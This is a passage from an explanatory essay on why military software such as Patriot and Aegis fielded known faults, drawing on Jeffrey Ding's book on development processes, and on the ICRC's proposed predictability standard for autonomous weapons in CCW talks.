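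Alpha Battery's officers in 2003 reportedly showed this kind of wariness when they held their fire. An experienced crew might likewise learn when to distrust a learned model without being able to explain its decisions. Wood similarly compares advanced AI systems with animals in combat roles, whose handlers learn to predict them through long training together. But this knowledge takes time to build, and a single retraining of the model could make some of it out of date.

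Crews' own workarounds can also cause accidents. *Machine Failing* describes the destroyer USS John S. McCain, whose captain had grown used to running a confusing navigation system in backup mode, which removed some of its built-in safeguards. In August 2017 the ship turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors.

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who wrote *Machine Failing*, thinks both theories focus too much on what happens after a weapon enters service. He traces the accidents to the usual "waterfall" development process, in which operators try the system only near the end. By then, a confusing display is hard to improve, engineers have had little chance to learn how crews will use the weapon, and the hazards that operators report are expensive to remove.

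Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding also found that the 153-page official report on the Vincennes refers to Captain Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which developed Aegis. Investigators who leave out the developer are unlikely to discover why a known weakness stayed in the design.

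As a contrast, Ding examines software by Kessel Run, the US Air Force's in-house software developer, which works in short cycles with constant feedback from users. The Air Force used one of Kessel Run's tools to schedule flights during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the developers made several corrections within 12 hours.

One success with a scheduling tool is weak evidence about weapons, and Ding himself doubts that such methods suit nuclear command systems. Patriot's clock fault suggests that rapid changes also carry risks.

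Ding's theory is still the best explanation of why so many known faults went unfixed, which was the most common pattern in the Patriot cases. Ding accepts that it explains the false tracks less well than normal accident theory does. If he is right, armed forces that buy learned models through the same process will field them with known faults too. Involving crews earlier would help with both hand-coded and learned software, since crews could point out missing situations to the people who write the rules or choose the training data.

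### The Red Cross's standard for predictability

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that bans "unpredictable" autonomous weapons. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes these as weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The ICRC counts mines and close-in guns as autonomous weapons, so having hand-coded rules would not exempt a weapon from the ban. But it is particularly concerned about opaque systems, such as those in which machine learning changes how the weapon functions after activation.

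Hand-coded logic meets some parts of this standard better than others. Engineers could explain Patriot's clock error after investigating it, but they did not predict its effect on Alpha Battery. With a learned model, testers might be able to predict the error rate well even though nobody could explain the individual errors. Wood would give priority to the crew's ability to predict the weapon's behavior, while the ICRC also asks for explanation.

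Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the ICRC does not want to prohibit all autonomous weapons. For those that remain legal, it proposes limits on target types and on the area and duration of operation, and it would allow their use only where no civilians are present. Such limits would make both kinds of software more predictable, as they already do for close-in guns.

In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* supported draft rules that states had been discussing in Geneva. The draft would ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. It would also require testing in realistic and variable conditions, which were missing from the Aegis tests GAO criticised in 1988. Weapons would have to be "adequately predictable and reliable", but the working paper gives no figure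 for what counts as adequate.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 20 November, the ICRC (2026) regretted that states at a review conference of the treaty had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.
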